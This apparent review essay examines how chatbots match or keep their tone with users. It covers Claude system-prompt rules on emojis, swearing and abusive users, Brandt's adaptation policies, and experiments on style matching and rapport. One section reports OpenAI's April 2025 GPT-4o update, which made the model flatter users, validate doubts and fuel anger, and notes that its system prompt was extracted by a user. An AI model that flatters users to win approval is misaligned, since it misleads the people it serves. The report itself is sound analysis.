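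Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a constitution in January 2026 describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. The constitution compares Claude to an actor, who can change voice and manner to suit the setting while remaining the same person. It also tells Claude not to flatter people. Like the Spec, it allows the chatbot to match a user's tone but asks it to keep its values the same, and it doesn't specify how much the chatbot should match.

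### Emojis and swearing in Claude's prompts

The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps are more specific. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, dated 18 January 2026, told Claude not to use emojis unless the user asked for them or "if the person's message immediately prior contains an emoji", and to be judicious even then. *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a page with a Spanish title but the prompt in English, marks changes since November 2025. The emoji rule is unmarked, so it is at least that old. The same rule appears in the prompt for Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026).

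Both prompts also say that Claude never curses unless the user asks it to or "curses a lot themselves", and then only "quite sparingly". This rule is still in the prompt of 1 September 2026 in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and in the prompt of 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), with "quite" removed. The tone sections of those two prompts no longer mention emojis.

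Both rules make Claude more likely to use emojis or swear if the user does, but they work over different lengths of time. The emoji rule depends only on the user's last message. If a user writes "We got the flat!" with a party popper, Claude may answer with an emoji, but if the next message is just "What does a surveyor cost?", Claude should answer without one. The swearing rule applies only if the user swears habitually, so one "damn" isn't enough. Even if the user swears in every sentence, Claude should swear only occasionally.

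Several other rules in the same prompts affect matching:

| Rule for Claude | Prompts with the rule | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Use emojis only if the user asks or has just used one | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Reciprocity |
| Swear only if the user asks or swears a lot | All four | Reciprocity |
| Leave out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats | Fable 5.1 | Reciprocity, roughly |
| Don't describe actions between asterisks unless the user asks | Opus 4.5 | Maintenance |
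| Use a warm tone | All four | Maintenance |
| Don't become more submissive when the user becomes abusive | All four | Maintenance |
| Don't quote or paraphrase the user's messages unless asked | Opus 5 | Maintenance |
| Don't reflect difficult emotions back in a way that amplifies them | All four | A limit on reciprocity |

The rule on asterisks is stricter than the one on emojis. Claude may reply to a waving-hand emoji with one of its own, but it should not reply to "*waves*" with a similar action unless the user asks for one.

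Of these four prompts, only the one for Opus 5 has the rule against quoting and paraphrasing. Anthropic's reason is that repeating people's words can come across as rude. Instruction-tuned models tended to repeat names more than people do, so the rule may reduce a kind of matching that tuning encouraged.

None of these rules requires Claude to compensate for a user's tone. Claude is supposed to be warm to an angry user, but the same goes for every other user. The closest rule is the instruction not to amplify painful emotions. Under it, Claude should avoid deepening a user's despair, but it doesn't have to become more cheerful as the user becomes sadder.

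### How Claude should treat rude users

Anthropic has several times changed how Claude should respond to rude users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a passage from November 2025 that allowed Claude to "insist on kindness and dignity" from someone who insulted it. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced this with an instruction to stay steadily helpful, admit mistakes and keep working on the problem without grovelling.

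Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompt for Fable 5, released in June, instead told Claude to stay polite to an abusive user, give one warning and then, if necessary, end the conversation. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 went back to steady helpfulness.

All of these versions keep Claude from returning the abuse. The steady version also addresses dominance. Interpersonal complementarity predicts that people respond to dominance with submission, as a chatbot would if it apologised more each time a user shouted. Under Anthropic's rule, a user's dominance should not make Claude more or less submissive.

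### What a published prompt leaves out

A published system prompt can hint at how a model behaved before, but it doesn't show how often the model obeys it. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that such a prompt often lists things the model used to do until someone told it not to. On that reading, an earlier Claude used too many emojis. Anthropic may have dropped the rule about emojis because newer models no longer need it or because it now wants more emojis, or it may have moved the rule elsewhere.

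The last possibility is hard to rule out because Anthropic doesn't publish all the instructions it gives its models. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, it described detailed rules that were missing from the published prompt and said they came from another layer of instructions. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic says.

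The published prompts also don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude through its programming interface. A bank building such a product has to write its own rule about swearing or rely on what Claude learned in training.

### What happened to GPT-4o

An instruction to match users was part of a public embarrassment for OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they wrote. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April as a stopgap and began withdrawing the update the next day.

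On 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI did not publish the system prompts involved. Willison posted a comparison of the old and new versions on 29 April, using text that the pseudonymous user Pliny the Liberator had extracted from ChatGPT. According to that text, the old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and "match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be warm but honest and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

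OpenAI replaced the instruction to reciprocate the user's style with something closer to maintenance, an instruction to show everyone the same honest warmth. The new prompt also added a warning against flattery. Any improvement could therefore have come from either change, so it doesn't establish that matching the user's style caused the flattery. OpenAI then replaced the model itself, which makes the effect of the prompt even harder to isolate.

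Telling a model to match the user's style may still make it agree with the user more. "Vibe" is a vague word, and a model told to match an excited user's vibe might praise the user's business plan as well as copy the exclamation marks. "Preferences" could include a preference for hearing good news. Developers could test this by giving the same model four prompts, one with both the line on matching and the warning, one with neither, and two with only one of them, then scoring the replies separately for style and for agreement. If the line on matching increased agreement even with the warning, developers would have reason to worry about that line.

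The complaint about fuelled anger is more relevant to tone, because a model can match a user's anger without flattering anyone. But OpenAI's explanation included no measurement of how much the model's anger varied with the user's.

### Letting users choose

Developers can also leave the choice to the user. In late 2025, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's preset personalities, which included professional, candid and quirky ones, and let users adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. As of November 2026, Claude's settings let users describe the tone they want under "user preferences" and choose a writing style separately.

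These settings mostly change a bot's usual tone, not its slope. The parcel bot, with a usual tone of +2 and a slope of one-third, cooled to +1 when its customer's tone dropped by three units. If the customer had chosen a cooler personality with a usual tone of 0, the bot would have fallen to −1. It would have been colder throughout but reacted just as much to the customer's mood. A preset "cynical" personality that is equally sarcastic to everyone would be maintenance, even if it suits a sarcastic user.

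A user can ask for more or less matching, for instance by writing "Stay calm even if I'm not" in the preferences. This is a request for a slope of zero, meaning that the bot's tone shouldn't change with the user's. The user can't easily check whether the bot complies.

### Setting the amount with a program

T. James Brandt of the University of Minnesota designed a system that controls adaptation numerically, using a loop that runs once for every user message (*Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, 2025).

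The program first scores the message on eight features: informality, sentiment, average sentence length, readability, the share of function words, and the rates of social, thinking-related and emotional words. It expresses each score as the number of standard deviations from the bot's usual style, which Brandt determined from 1,221 messages by a version of the bot that didn't adapt.

Next, a rule called a policy combines the user's style with the style of the bot's last reply to set a target style for the new reply. The program turns the target into plain instructions, such as "Adopt a casual, relaxed tone", and adds them to a fixed prompt that describes the bot, a friendly virtual companion called Kagami. A language model then writes the reply. The program measures the reply's style and uses it as the starting point for the next turn.

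Brandt's main policies differ in how they choose the target:

- The uncapped policy copies the user's current style.
- The smoothed policy moves part of the way from the bot's last style to the user's, in this case half.
- The capped policy moves towards the user's style, but by no more than 0.25 in total.
- The dead-band policy stays put if the user's style is within 0.1 of the bot's, and otherwise copies it.

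A combined policy smooths the change first and then caps it.

As an example with only two of the eight features, formality and sentence length, suppose the bot's last reply was in its usual style, so both scores are 0. The user's next message is more informal by 0.6 and has sentences shorter by 0.8. The total distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.

| Policy | Target informality | Target sentence length |
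|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Smoothed | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Capped | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Dead-band | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Smoothed and capped | 0.15 | −0.20 |

The dead-band policy copies the user completely because a distance of 1 is well over its threshold of 0.1. Smoothing makes no difference to the combined policy here, because half the distance is 0.5 and the cap cuts that to 0.25. Brandt found that, for this reason, the capped and combined policies gave practically identical results in three public collections of dialogue.

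These policies control how fast the bot adapts more than how far. If the user keeps writing in the same style, the capped bot will match it completely after four turns, and the smoothed bot will be about 94% of the way there. A developer who wants the bot to keep some of its own character needs another rule. Brandt tested one that moves the bot back towards its usual style whenever it gets too far from it. The virtual patient that drifted back towards its default warmth had a similar rule.

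### What the bot gains and loses

Brandt uses "synchrony" for how similar the bot's reply is to the user's current message, and "stability" for how similar it is to the bot's own previous reply. When the user's style changes, the bot can't both match it and stay stable.

Both scores are cosine similarities, which compare the direction of two sets of numbers and ignore their size. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite directions. A bot can therefore score high without matching the user closely. In the example above, the capped bot's target has a synchrony of 1 even though it moved only a quarter of the way, because informality and sentence length changed in the right proportions.

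The trade-off appears on the next turn. Suppose the user's informality rises to 0.8 and the sentences become 0.6 longer than the bot's usual ones.

| Policy | Synchrony | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Smoothed | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Capped | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Brandt ran the same kind of calculation on real messages from a study in which 162 people chatted with Kagami for ten minutes. The uncapped policy had a synchrony of 1 and a stability of 0.542. The smoothed and capped policy raised stability by 62% to 0.878 but lowered synchrony by 17% to 0.829. The bot switched between formal, neutral and informal language in 9.2% of turns, down from 25.4% under the uncapped policy.

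The simulation assumes that the bot hits its target exactly, and under the uncapped policy that target is the user's own style. The policy's perfect synchrony therefore follows from the setup and is not a finding. Its stability of 0.542 is just the users' own consistency from one message to the next. No language model wrote any replies for this part of the work.

The downside of stability also depends on the type of conversation. Brandt repeated the simulation on everyday dialogues (DailyDialog), chats between people playing assigned characters (Persona-Chat) and conversations about emotional situations (EmpatheticDialogues).

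| Conversations | Uncapped stability | Smoothed and capped stability | Smoothed and capped synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with Kagami | 0.542 | 0.878 | 0.829 |
| DailyDialog | 0.183 | 0.756 | 0.812 |
| Persona-Chat | 0.140 | 0.869 | 0.550 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.247 | 0.726 | 0.903 |

The loss of synchrony was 19% in DailyDialog, 45% in Persona-Chat and 10% in EmpatheticDialogues. Brandt writes that the loss was larger in the public collections, but this is true of only the first two. The main policies ranked in the same order everywhere, with smoothing between copying and capping on both measures, which is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic.

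The comparison with a bot that never adapts is less reliable. Brandt reports a synchrony of 0.079 for that bot in the Kagami chats. But the bot's usual style is the average of the same messages that set the scale, so by the method Brandt describes, that style should be zero on every feature. A set of zeros has no direction, so the 0.079 may reflect only rounding errors.

### When a real model writes the replies

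Brandt also replayed 25 of the conversations with GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 writing the replies. The smoothed and capped policy raised stability over the uncapped policy by 0.131 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.163 for Claude, less than half the gain in the simulation. Synchrony fell by about 0.083 with both models.

Under the uncapped policy, which told the models to copy the user's style at every turn, average synchrony was about 0.00 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.04 for Claude, according to an appendix. The models were hardly matching their users on Brandt's eight features, so the cap had little matching to reduce.

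Translating the numbers into words may be partly responsible. The program adds an instruction when a feature passes a threshold, but "Adopt a casual, relaxed tone" doesn't specify whether to aim for 0.3 or 0.6. The models' default styles may also have weakened the instructions' effect, as GPT-5's did in the shape-describing games.

Another explanation is that the eight features are a poor measure of style. Across 2,470 turns, the synchrony score based on them had almost no correlation (0.062) with language style matching (LSM). A model trained to recognise style gave the uncapped replies an average similarity to the user of about 0.70. But Brandt reports no score for replies paired with unrelated messages, so it is hard to say whether 0.70 is high.

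Brandt recommends smoothing for companions and tutors, which need to be responsive, and a cap or leash for customer service, where a company wants a consistent brand. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that users notice instability and dislike it. In one example, a user who has been writing formally suddenly asks, "lol ok nvm. u good?" The uncapped bot replies "yo im good! just chillin", while the smoothed and capped bot begins "Haha, of course" and continues in ordinary English. Brandt considers the second reply more coherent, but some users would probably prefer the first.

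No user judged the policies in these simulations. The users' messages were also fixed in advance, so users couldn't become more formal in response to a formal bot or complain about a strange one. In a separate experiment, Brandt and Wang tested an adaptive companion on live users, comparing copying the user's style with keeping a fixed one.

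## Does matching build rapport and satisfaction?

The usual case for a chatbot that matches its users goes like this:

1. When two people match each other's way of talking, they tend to have more rapport, a sense of closeness and ease.
2. The matching causes at least some of that rapport.
3. People respond to chatbots socially, much as they respond to other people.
4. So a chatbot that matches its users will build rapport with them and leave them more satisfied.

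The conclusion also depends on the rarely stated assumption that a program can produce the same kind of matching that works between people.

### Matching and liking between people

Researchers recorded 40 four-minute speed dates between students and scored each pair's language style matching (LSM), or how similarly they used function words. Both people wanted to meet again in six of the 18 pairs who scored above the median (33%), compared with two of the other 22 (9%), though these numbers are small. They also scored the instant messages of 86 couples. Three months later, 77% of the higher-scoring couples were still together, compared with 54% of the others. On the speed dates, LSM was almost unrelated to how similar the two people thought they were, so it isn't just a sign that they felt alike.

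Text chat gives less consistent results. *Linguistic Style Accommodation Shapes Impression Formation and Rapport in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Muir, Joinson and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2002 study by Niederhoffer and Pennebaker in which pairs matched each other's style online, but the degree of matching was unrelated to the rapport they reported. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker thought that matching reflects how engaged people are in a conversation. People can be engaged without liking each other, as in a furious argument.

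Muir and colleagues found that the link also depends on who has the power. They had students chat by instant message for five minutes at a time. "Workers" pitched business ideas, such as a new smartwatch, to "judges", who could award them extra money. Other students discussed ideas as equals, with no money at stake. The researchers measured how far each person moved from their own usual style towards or away from each partner's.

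Equals gave higher rapport ratings to partners who had moved towards their style. Judges' ratings didn't depend on whether the worker had done so. Workers gave lower ratings to judges who had moved towards them, both in the first study and in a second one with different students.

All of these differences were tiny. A judge who moved 0.1 further towards a worker's style, roughly how much people's average scores varied, got a rapport rating about 0.2 points lower. Among equals, the same move went with a rating less than 0.1 points higher. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. On average, every group moved away from its partners' styles, but the workers moved away less than the judges did.

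Muir and colleagues randomly assigned the roles but did not randomly assign the matching, so these results are correlations. For example, a judge who kept asking short, sceptical questions might have ended up with a style closer to the worker's, but annoyed the worker by being sceptical.

An earlier face-to-face study by the same team, *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon*, did find that less powerful speakers who adapted their language more to the other person's made a better impression. A customer-service chatbot is in a similar position to the workers because it has to please someone who can give it a bad rating or leave. But most of these chatbots use text, where the workers' matching made no difference.

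### Does the matching come first?

These studies did not control how much people matched each other, so the liking may have come before the matching. Someone who is attracted to a partner may listen more closely and pick up more of the partner's style. Or the two may have talked alike before they met.

*Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* separates some of these possibilities by comparing how far two people's styles converged during a conversation with how similar they were already. In four-minute face-to-face conversations, both men and women were more interested in contacting a partner the more their styles had converged. Men were also more interested in women whose usual style was like their own. In eight-minute online chats, matching predicted men's interest but not women's. Earlier similarity probably doesn't explain the whole link between matching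 and liking, but attraction could still be causing the convergence.

To find out whether copying itself has an effect, an experimenter has to decide who gets copied. In *Mimicry for money*, the psychologist Rick van Baaren (2003) had a waitress repeat the orders of half her customers word for word. The customers she copied left larger tips. ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* reported that these tips were almost twice as large, but it described 59 waiters instead of one waitress, so its figure may be unreliable. A second experiment also recorded the average tip beforehand. Tips rose above that level when the waitress copied her customers, so the difference didn't arise only because customers disliked not being copied.

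In another restaurant study, van Baaren found that servers got larger tips when they repeated customers' own words than when they paraphrased the order aloud or wrote it down in front of them. Customers knew in every case that the server had taken their order, so reassurance that the order was right probably doesn't fully explain why repeating it increases tips.

The bigger tips are good evidence that copying someone's words can change how they behave, but tips don't measure rapport. *Copycat waitresses get bigger tips* (Whitfield, 2003) reports that copied diners were more generous "to staff and others", so copying may put people in a generous mood without making them feel close to the person who copied them. The servers also knew whom they were copying and may have been a little warmer to those customers.

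The restaurant experiments also tested a different kind of matching from the speed dates. A waitress who repeats "the onion soup and a small beer" is mainly repeating the customer's nouns, which LSM ignores. The experiments therefore support repeating content words, but the evidence for matching pronouns and articles is still only correlational.

### A friendly guide and a curt one

People respond to a chatbot's manner. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 Americans to imagine that they had lost their phone and documents in a foreign city and had to find their embassy on a map. One group got directions from a friendly version of a chatbot called NAVI, another got them from a direct version, and a third read written instructions without a chatbot. Both versions of NAVI ran on GPT-4.1 and described the same route.

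Users of the friendly version were more satisfied with the conversation, rating it about 102 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 96 for the direct version. They were also more likely to find the embassy (76% versus 62%). However, they didn't find the conversation more natural or NAVI more helpful. The group with no chatbot was the most successful.

The difference in success may not have come from tone. The friendly version had instructions to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused, while the direct version had instructions to be curt and never suggest a follow-up question. Several landmarks had lookalikes, and NAVI was supposed to explain which was right only if the user asked. A user who had been getting curt answers may have been less willing to ask which of two churches NAVI meant.

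Neither version adapted its assigned style to the user, so the study is evidence about friendliness, not matching. In any experiment on matching, a bot that copies the user's warmth will be friendlier than usual to friendly users and colder than usual to brusque ones, so users may be reacting to the warmth rather than the copying.

Derner and colleagues also found that, on the whole, users didn't start to write like NAVI. Users of the friendly version didn't write longer messages, and there was no clear sign that they used more of its positive vocabulary. The use of some types of word, such as personal pronouns and numbers, did rise and fall together in NAVI's and users' messages. But anyone following directions like "four blocks to the west" will probably mention numbers, and a correlation can't show whether users were adapting to NAVI or NAVI to them. So users can respond to a chatbot's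 tone without adopting it, at least in a conversation of a few minutes about a map.

### Early chatbots that copied their users

In *Talk to Me on My Level*, Spillner and Wenig (2021) tested copying a user's language with Konrad, a chatbot that answered questions about films at an invented cinema. One version filled in fixed templates. Another replaced words in the template with the user's own, so if someone asked about a film's "story", the answer used "story" rather than "plot". The last version built its answer out of the user's question, turning "When does the movie start?" into "The movie starts at 20:00". It also copied emojis, punctuation and whether the user began sentences with a capital letter. None of the versions used a large language model to write answers.

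Seventy-five people used Konrad to choose a film, 25 with each version. An asterisk marks a score that differed significantly from the score for fixed templates.

| Version | Workload (out of 100) | Frustration (out of 100) | Engagement (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 45.6 | 54.6 | 2.71 |
| User's words | 37.0 | 36.2* | 3.04* |
| User's words and sentence structure | 34.4* | 38.2 | 2.94 |

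Copying seems to have made the task easier, but it didn't make Konrad more likeable. Users rated all three versions about equally on qualities such as friendliness, politeness and naturalness. Accommodation theory gives two reasons for converging, to win approval and to be understood, and this result fits the second. Konrad failed to answer about 23% of questions properly, so users had good reason to wonder whether it had understood them. Repeating their own word would have helped reassure them. Such copying may help less with current chatbots, which already repeat many of their users' words.

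Spillner and Wenig also concluded that users copied Konrad more when it copied them. Users' sentences had the same structure as Konrad's previous one 14% of the time when Konrad used fixed templates, and 23% of the time when it copied their sentence structure. But that increase could occur even if users didn't adapt. If someone always asks questions in the same form and Konrad copies that form, their next question will match Konrad's last answer.

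In 2019, Hoegen and colleagues tested a voice-based agent that matched a user's whole conversational style. According to Ungruh, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Insights From a Study on Subtle Mimicry in Human-Agent Interaction*, people with a "high consideration" style, who speak in a structured way and avoid interrupting, found a matching agent more trustworthy, but people with a "high involvement" style, who leave short silences and often talk over each other, did not. There was also no evidence that matching improved the quality of the interaction. Spillner and Wenig describe the same study more favourably, saying that users in general trusted the agent more when it matched them.

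Ungruh and colleagues had 48 people each interview a virtual agent four times over Zoom. They read their questions from a script, which was formal in two interviews and informal in the other two. The agent answered in either a matching or a mismatching style, with greetings such as "Good day, I am pleased to meet you" or "Hey, cool to meet you". Half of the users saw the agent's face, and half heard only her voice.

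When asked which interview they liked best, 30 people chose one with matching styles and 18 chose one without. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The order of the interviews may have mattered more, since 20 people chose the last agent they met and only one chose the first. Rapport was almost the same, averaging 4.59 out of 7 when the styles matched and 4.55 when they didn't.

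These users had little chance to feel that the agent was matching them personally. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 seconds, and 45 of the 48 people said their everyday speech was informal. When they read out a formal script and got a formal answer, the agent was matching the script rather than their own usual style. Some said they liked an agent that talked the way they normally did, but when the script was formal, that would have been the mismatching agent.

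### A companion that followed its users' style

Brandt and Wang (2025) ran the most direct test with a modern language model in *The Adaptation Paradox*. They had 162 Americans chat for ten minutes with Kagami, the companion from Brandt's simulations. For half of the users, Kagami had a fixed style and was prompted to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, before each reply, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction at the start of the prompt, such as "Adopt a casual, friendly, and social tone in your response". Users didn't know which version they had.

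Users were more satisfied with the fixed version than with the adaptive one, by about 0.35 standard deviations, and found it more humanlike and more personal. Brandt and Wang had publicly registered their prediction that the adaptive version would do better before collecting any data. The table gives the p-value for each of the seven outcomes, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the style made no difference.

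| Outcome | p-value, fixed against adaptive |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | .009 |
| Seeming human | .022 |
| Personalization | .046 |
| Trust | .056 |
| Engagement | .072 |
| Rapport | .093 |
| Social presence | .151 |

By the usual standard of .05, the first three differences are significant and the one for rapport is not. But testing seven outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. After a standard correction for this (the Benjamini-Hochberg method), the p-value for satisfaction rises to .063, and none of the seven results is significant. Brandt and Wang applied this correction to their analysis of how the topic of conversation affected rapport, but not to these results.

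Users also rated how far the chatbot's language "seemed to adapt to the way I was talking". They gave the fixed version a higher score (4.14 out of 5) than the adaptive one (3.74), which is the "paradox" of the title. This is the strongest of the results, with a p-value of .003, and it would still be significant if it were counted as an eighth outcome.

So the experiment provides only moderate evidence that adapting did harm and no evidence that it helped, even though the researchers expected it to help and had chosen a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

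The experiment also varied the chatbot's picture. Some users created an avatar by describing it, for instance as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", some chose a ready-made animal, and the rest had no avatar. Users who created an avatar reported more rapport than those who chose one (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5). Brandt and Wang conclude that giving users visible control works better than copying them covertly. But neither group differed reliably from the users with no avatar, so the ready-made animals may have lowered rapport as much as the custom ones raised it.

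### Why the fixed style came out ahead

Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive bot's style changed so much from turn to turn that it stopped seeming like one coherent character. This is possible, and Brandt's smoothing and capping rules address that problem, but the experiment provides little evidence for it. Users also rated whether the chatbot had "used a consistent language style throughout the conversation", which comes very close to testing this explanation, but the paper doesn't report those ratings.

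A simpler explanation is that the adaptive bot hardly adapted. On average, its LSM with users did not differ significantly from the fixed bot's. Brandt and Wang call it objectively more adaptive because the fixed bot's score fell during the conversation while the adaptive bot's stayed steadier. The two trends differed by 0.006 per turn, or 0.06 over ten turns. If the averages were about equal and only the fixed bot's score fell, the fixed bot probably matched users slightly better at the start, when they were forming their first impressions. A falling score isn't obviously a fault, since similarity between people also fell by 0.006 per turn in the instant messages that Muir and colleagues studied.

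The language model may have been part of the problem. Kagami ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model that barely matched users in Brandt's replays even when instructed to copy them.

The instructions were also crude. The program could reduce a user's lower-case text, dry jokes and lack of exclamation marks to "casual". If the rest of the adaptive bot's prompt was the same as the fixed bot's, some adaptive bots were told to be both casual and moderately formal. A small model might handle that contradiction differently from one reply to the next, and so seem incoherent even if the user's style never changed.

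Friendliness could also explain the result. The fixed bot was told to be friendly to everyone, while the adaptive bot might have become less friendly to users who wrote short, plain messages. The NAVI experiment, which involved no matching, found a similar gap in satisfaction between a friendly bot and a direct one (0.36 standard deviations). Brandt and Wang could check this explanation by measuring how friendly their two bots' replies were.

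Finally, the fixed bot also adapted to some extent, because language models tend to match their users' wording anyway. The experiment therefore compared a model's ordinary matching with the same matching plus extra instructions. That would help explain how a bot with no instruction to adapt scored 4.14 out of 5 for adapting. Users may also have understood the question more broadly than the researchers did. If someone mentions a bad day at work and the bot asks about it, "adapt to the way I was talking" seems a fair description, whether or not the bot's use of prepositions has changed.

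If incoherence was the problem, a more coherent version of the same program should do better. If the bot hardly matched anyone, the experiment shows that these instructions didn't produce matching, and users might still like a bot that matched them well.

### Being copied and being understood

Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, compared two ways a machine can respond to a person. Twenty people in virtual-reality headsets talked to a virtual counsellor about moderately personal questions. In some conversations, the counsellor copied their smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching after about two to four seconds. In some, GPT-4o mini had instructions to reflect back what they had said, acknowledge the feeling behind it and offer reassurance, which the researchers call verbal attunement. Each person had four conversations, one with only the copying, one with only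 verbal attunement, one with both and one with neither.

The table gives the average rating for empathy.

| | No copying of movements | Copying of movements |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral language | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Attuned language | 50.9 | 51.7 |

Attuned language raised the rating by about 7 points on average, a statistically significant difference, while copying movements raised it by about 3 points, which was not significant. Copying movements also made the counsellor seem slightly more human, but that result just missed significance (p = .052).

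Twenty people are too few to rule out a useful effect of copying. Some of them also hardly smiled or moved, which gave the counsellor little to copy. Earlier results are mixed. Ungruh and colleagues cite two experiments by Hale and colleagues in which an agent copied people's head and body movements. The copying made people feel more rapport with the agent in the first experiment but not in the second.

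A counsellor can be attuned to someone without matching their style. If a user says, "my sister forgot my birthday again", an attuned counsellor might answer, "It sounds as though it hurt that your sister forgot." The reply is longer and more formal than the user's message, but it responds to what the user said and repeats the words "sister" and "forgot". One participant liked that the counsellor "used specific words I used", and said this made them feel seen.

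Attunement also depends on timing. Several participants complained that the counsellor, even when its language was attuned, interrupted them or started talking when they had paused to think. A bot that cuts someone off halfway through a story doesn't seem to be listening, however well it phrases the reply.

### Where the argument fails

The argument for chatbots that match their users is weakened because the studies behind it use "matching" to mean different things. It meant using pronouns and articles at similar rates in the speed-dating study, repeating an order in the restaurant study, and telling a language model to sound casual or social in Brandt and Wang's experiment. Evidence that one kind of matching works is only weak evidence that the others do.

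For function words, the weakest premise is that matching causes rapport. The findings would look much the same if people matched each other because they were interested and paying attention. A bot that adjusted its pronouns would then be imitating a side effect of interest, and there would be no reason to expect users to feel closer to it. The restaurant experiments do show that copying has an effect, but the effect was on tips, and the copying consisted of repeating the customer's order.

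There is better evidence for the premise that people respond socially to chatbots, but it is too general to support the conclusion. Users were more satisfied with a friendly guide and found an attuned counsellor more empathetic. These findings don't show that users respond to every signal that matters between people, especially one as hard to notice as how often a chatbot uses "a" and "the".

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that a program can produce the right kind of matching. That assumption failed in Brandt and Wang's experiment, where the instructions to adapt didn't raise the average LSM. As a result, none of these studies has fairly tested the argument with a modern chatbot. A fair test would need a bot that is as friendly as an ordinary one but measurably matches its users more. It would also need to last more than ten minutes, since rapport between people usually takes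 longer than that.

These findings give developers more reason to have a chatbot copy a user's vocabulary than the user's style. If a customer says "hob", the bot should say "hob" too, even if its documentation says "cooktop". Konrad's users were less frustrated when it copied their words this way, although they didn't like it any better.

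## When contrast works better than matching

Some people may get on better with a chatbot that is unlike them. A shy user might want one that keeps the conversation going, and a furious user might want one that stays calm. A developer can meet the shy user's need with a fixed, outgoing personality, but meeting the furious user's need depends on how the bot responds to anger.

### Do people prefer a machine like themselves?

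Early experiments on personality had conflicting results. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then had each person work on a problem with either a dominant or a submissive computer. The researchers had written every reply in advance. Both computers gave the same information, but the dominant one made assertions, gave commands, showed high confidence and always went first, while the submissive one asked questions, made suggestions and showed little confidence.

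People whose computer resembled them were more satisfied with the interaction (p < .05) and with their own performance, and they thought the computer more competent (p < .001). The theory of interpersonal complementarity predicts the opposite, that a dominant person should get on best with a partner who defers.

Isbister and Nass (2000) found that people preferred an on-screen character whose personality was the opposite of their own. The characters showed their personality through words and body language.

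*Can Robots Manifest Personality?* (2006) describes a similar result with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. From about 200 students, the researchers picked the 24 introverts and 24 extraverts with the clearest scores and had each play with an AIBO for 25 minutes. The outgoing AIBO spoke faster and louder than the quiet one, flashed more colourful lights and made bigger movements. Introverts rated the outgoing dog's intelligence at 5.67 out of 10 and the quiet dog's at 3.85. Extraverts gave the outgoing dog 4.20 and the quiet one 5.35. Ratings of how much people wanted to spend time with the dog followed the same pattern, as did ratings of enjoyment, though the enjoyment result just missed significance.

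### Why the results conflict

The robot researchers suggest that people prefer machines similar to themselves when they meet only text or a voice, and opposite ones when the machine has a body. This fits a 2001 experiment in which Nass and Lee found a preference for similar synthetic voices. Isbister and Nass had similarly suggested that people like similar strangers when they only read a description of them, but opposite ones when they interact. Their explanation fits the 1995 experiment less well, because its participants worked with the computer.

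Two later studies cast doubt on the body explanation. In *Building rapport with extraverted and introverted agents*, Brixey and Novick had 55 people play a survival game with Lina, an animated character stranded on a jungle island. The extraverted Lina used 63% more words than the introverted one, and her language was more positive and less formal. Lina had a body, so by that explanation people should have preferred the version unlike themselves. Instead, rapport was highest among extraverts with the extraverted Lina and lowest among introverts with the introverted one.

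Most of those differences could be due to chance, though, and the two Linas were too similar for a good test. All four groups rated the Lina they met above 4 out of 5 for extraversion. Some participants complained that the one meant to be introverted started too many conversations, particularly about herself.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, ran a much larger experiment using a chatbot without a body. They had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a topic with GPT-5, such as whether space exploration is worth the money. They instructed the model to be either outgoing or reserved, and to argue for or against. Introverts trusted the reserved version less than extraverts did, and were less satisfied with it. The two groups rated the outgoing version about equally. If people prefer similarity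 in a machine without a body, introverts should have liked the reserved version best.

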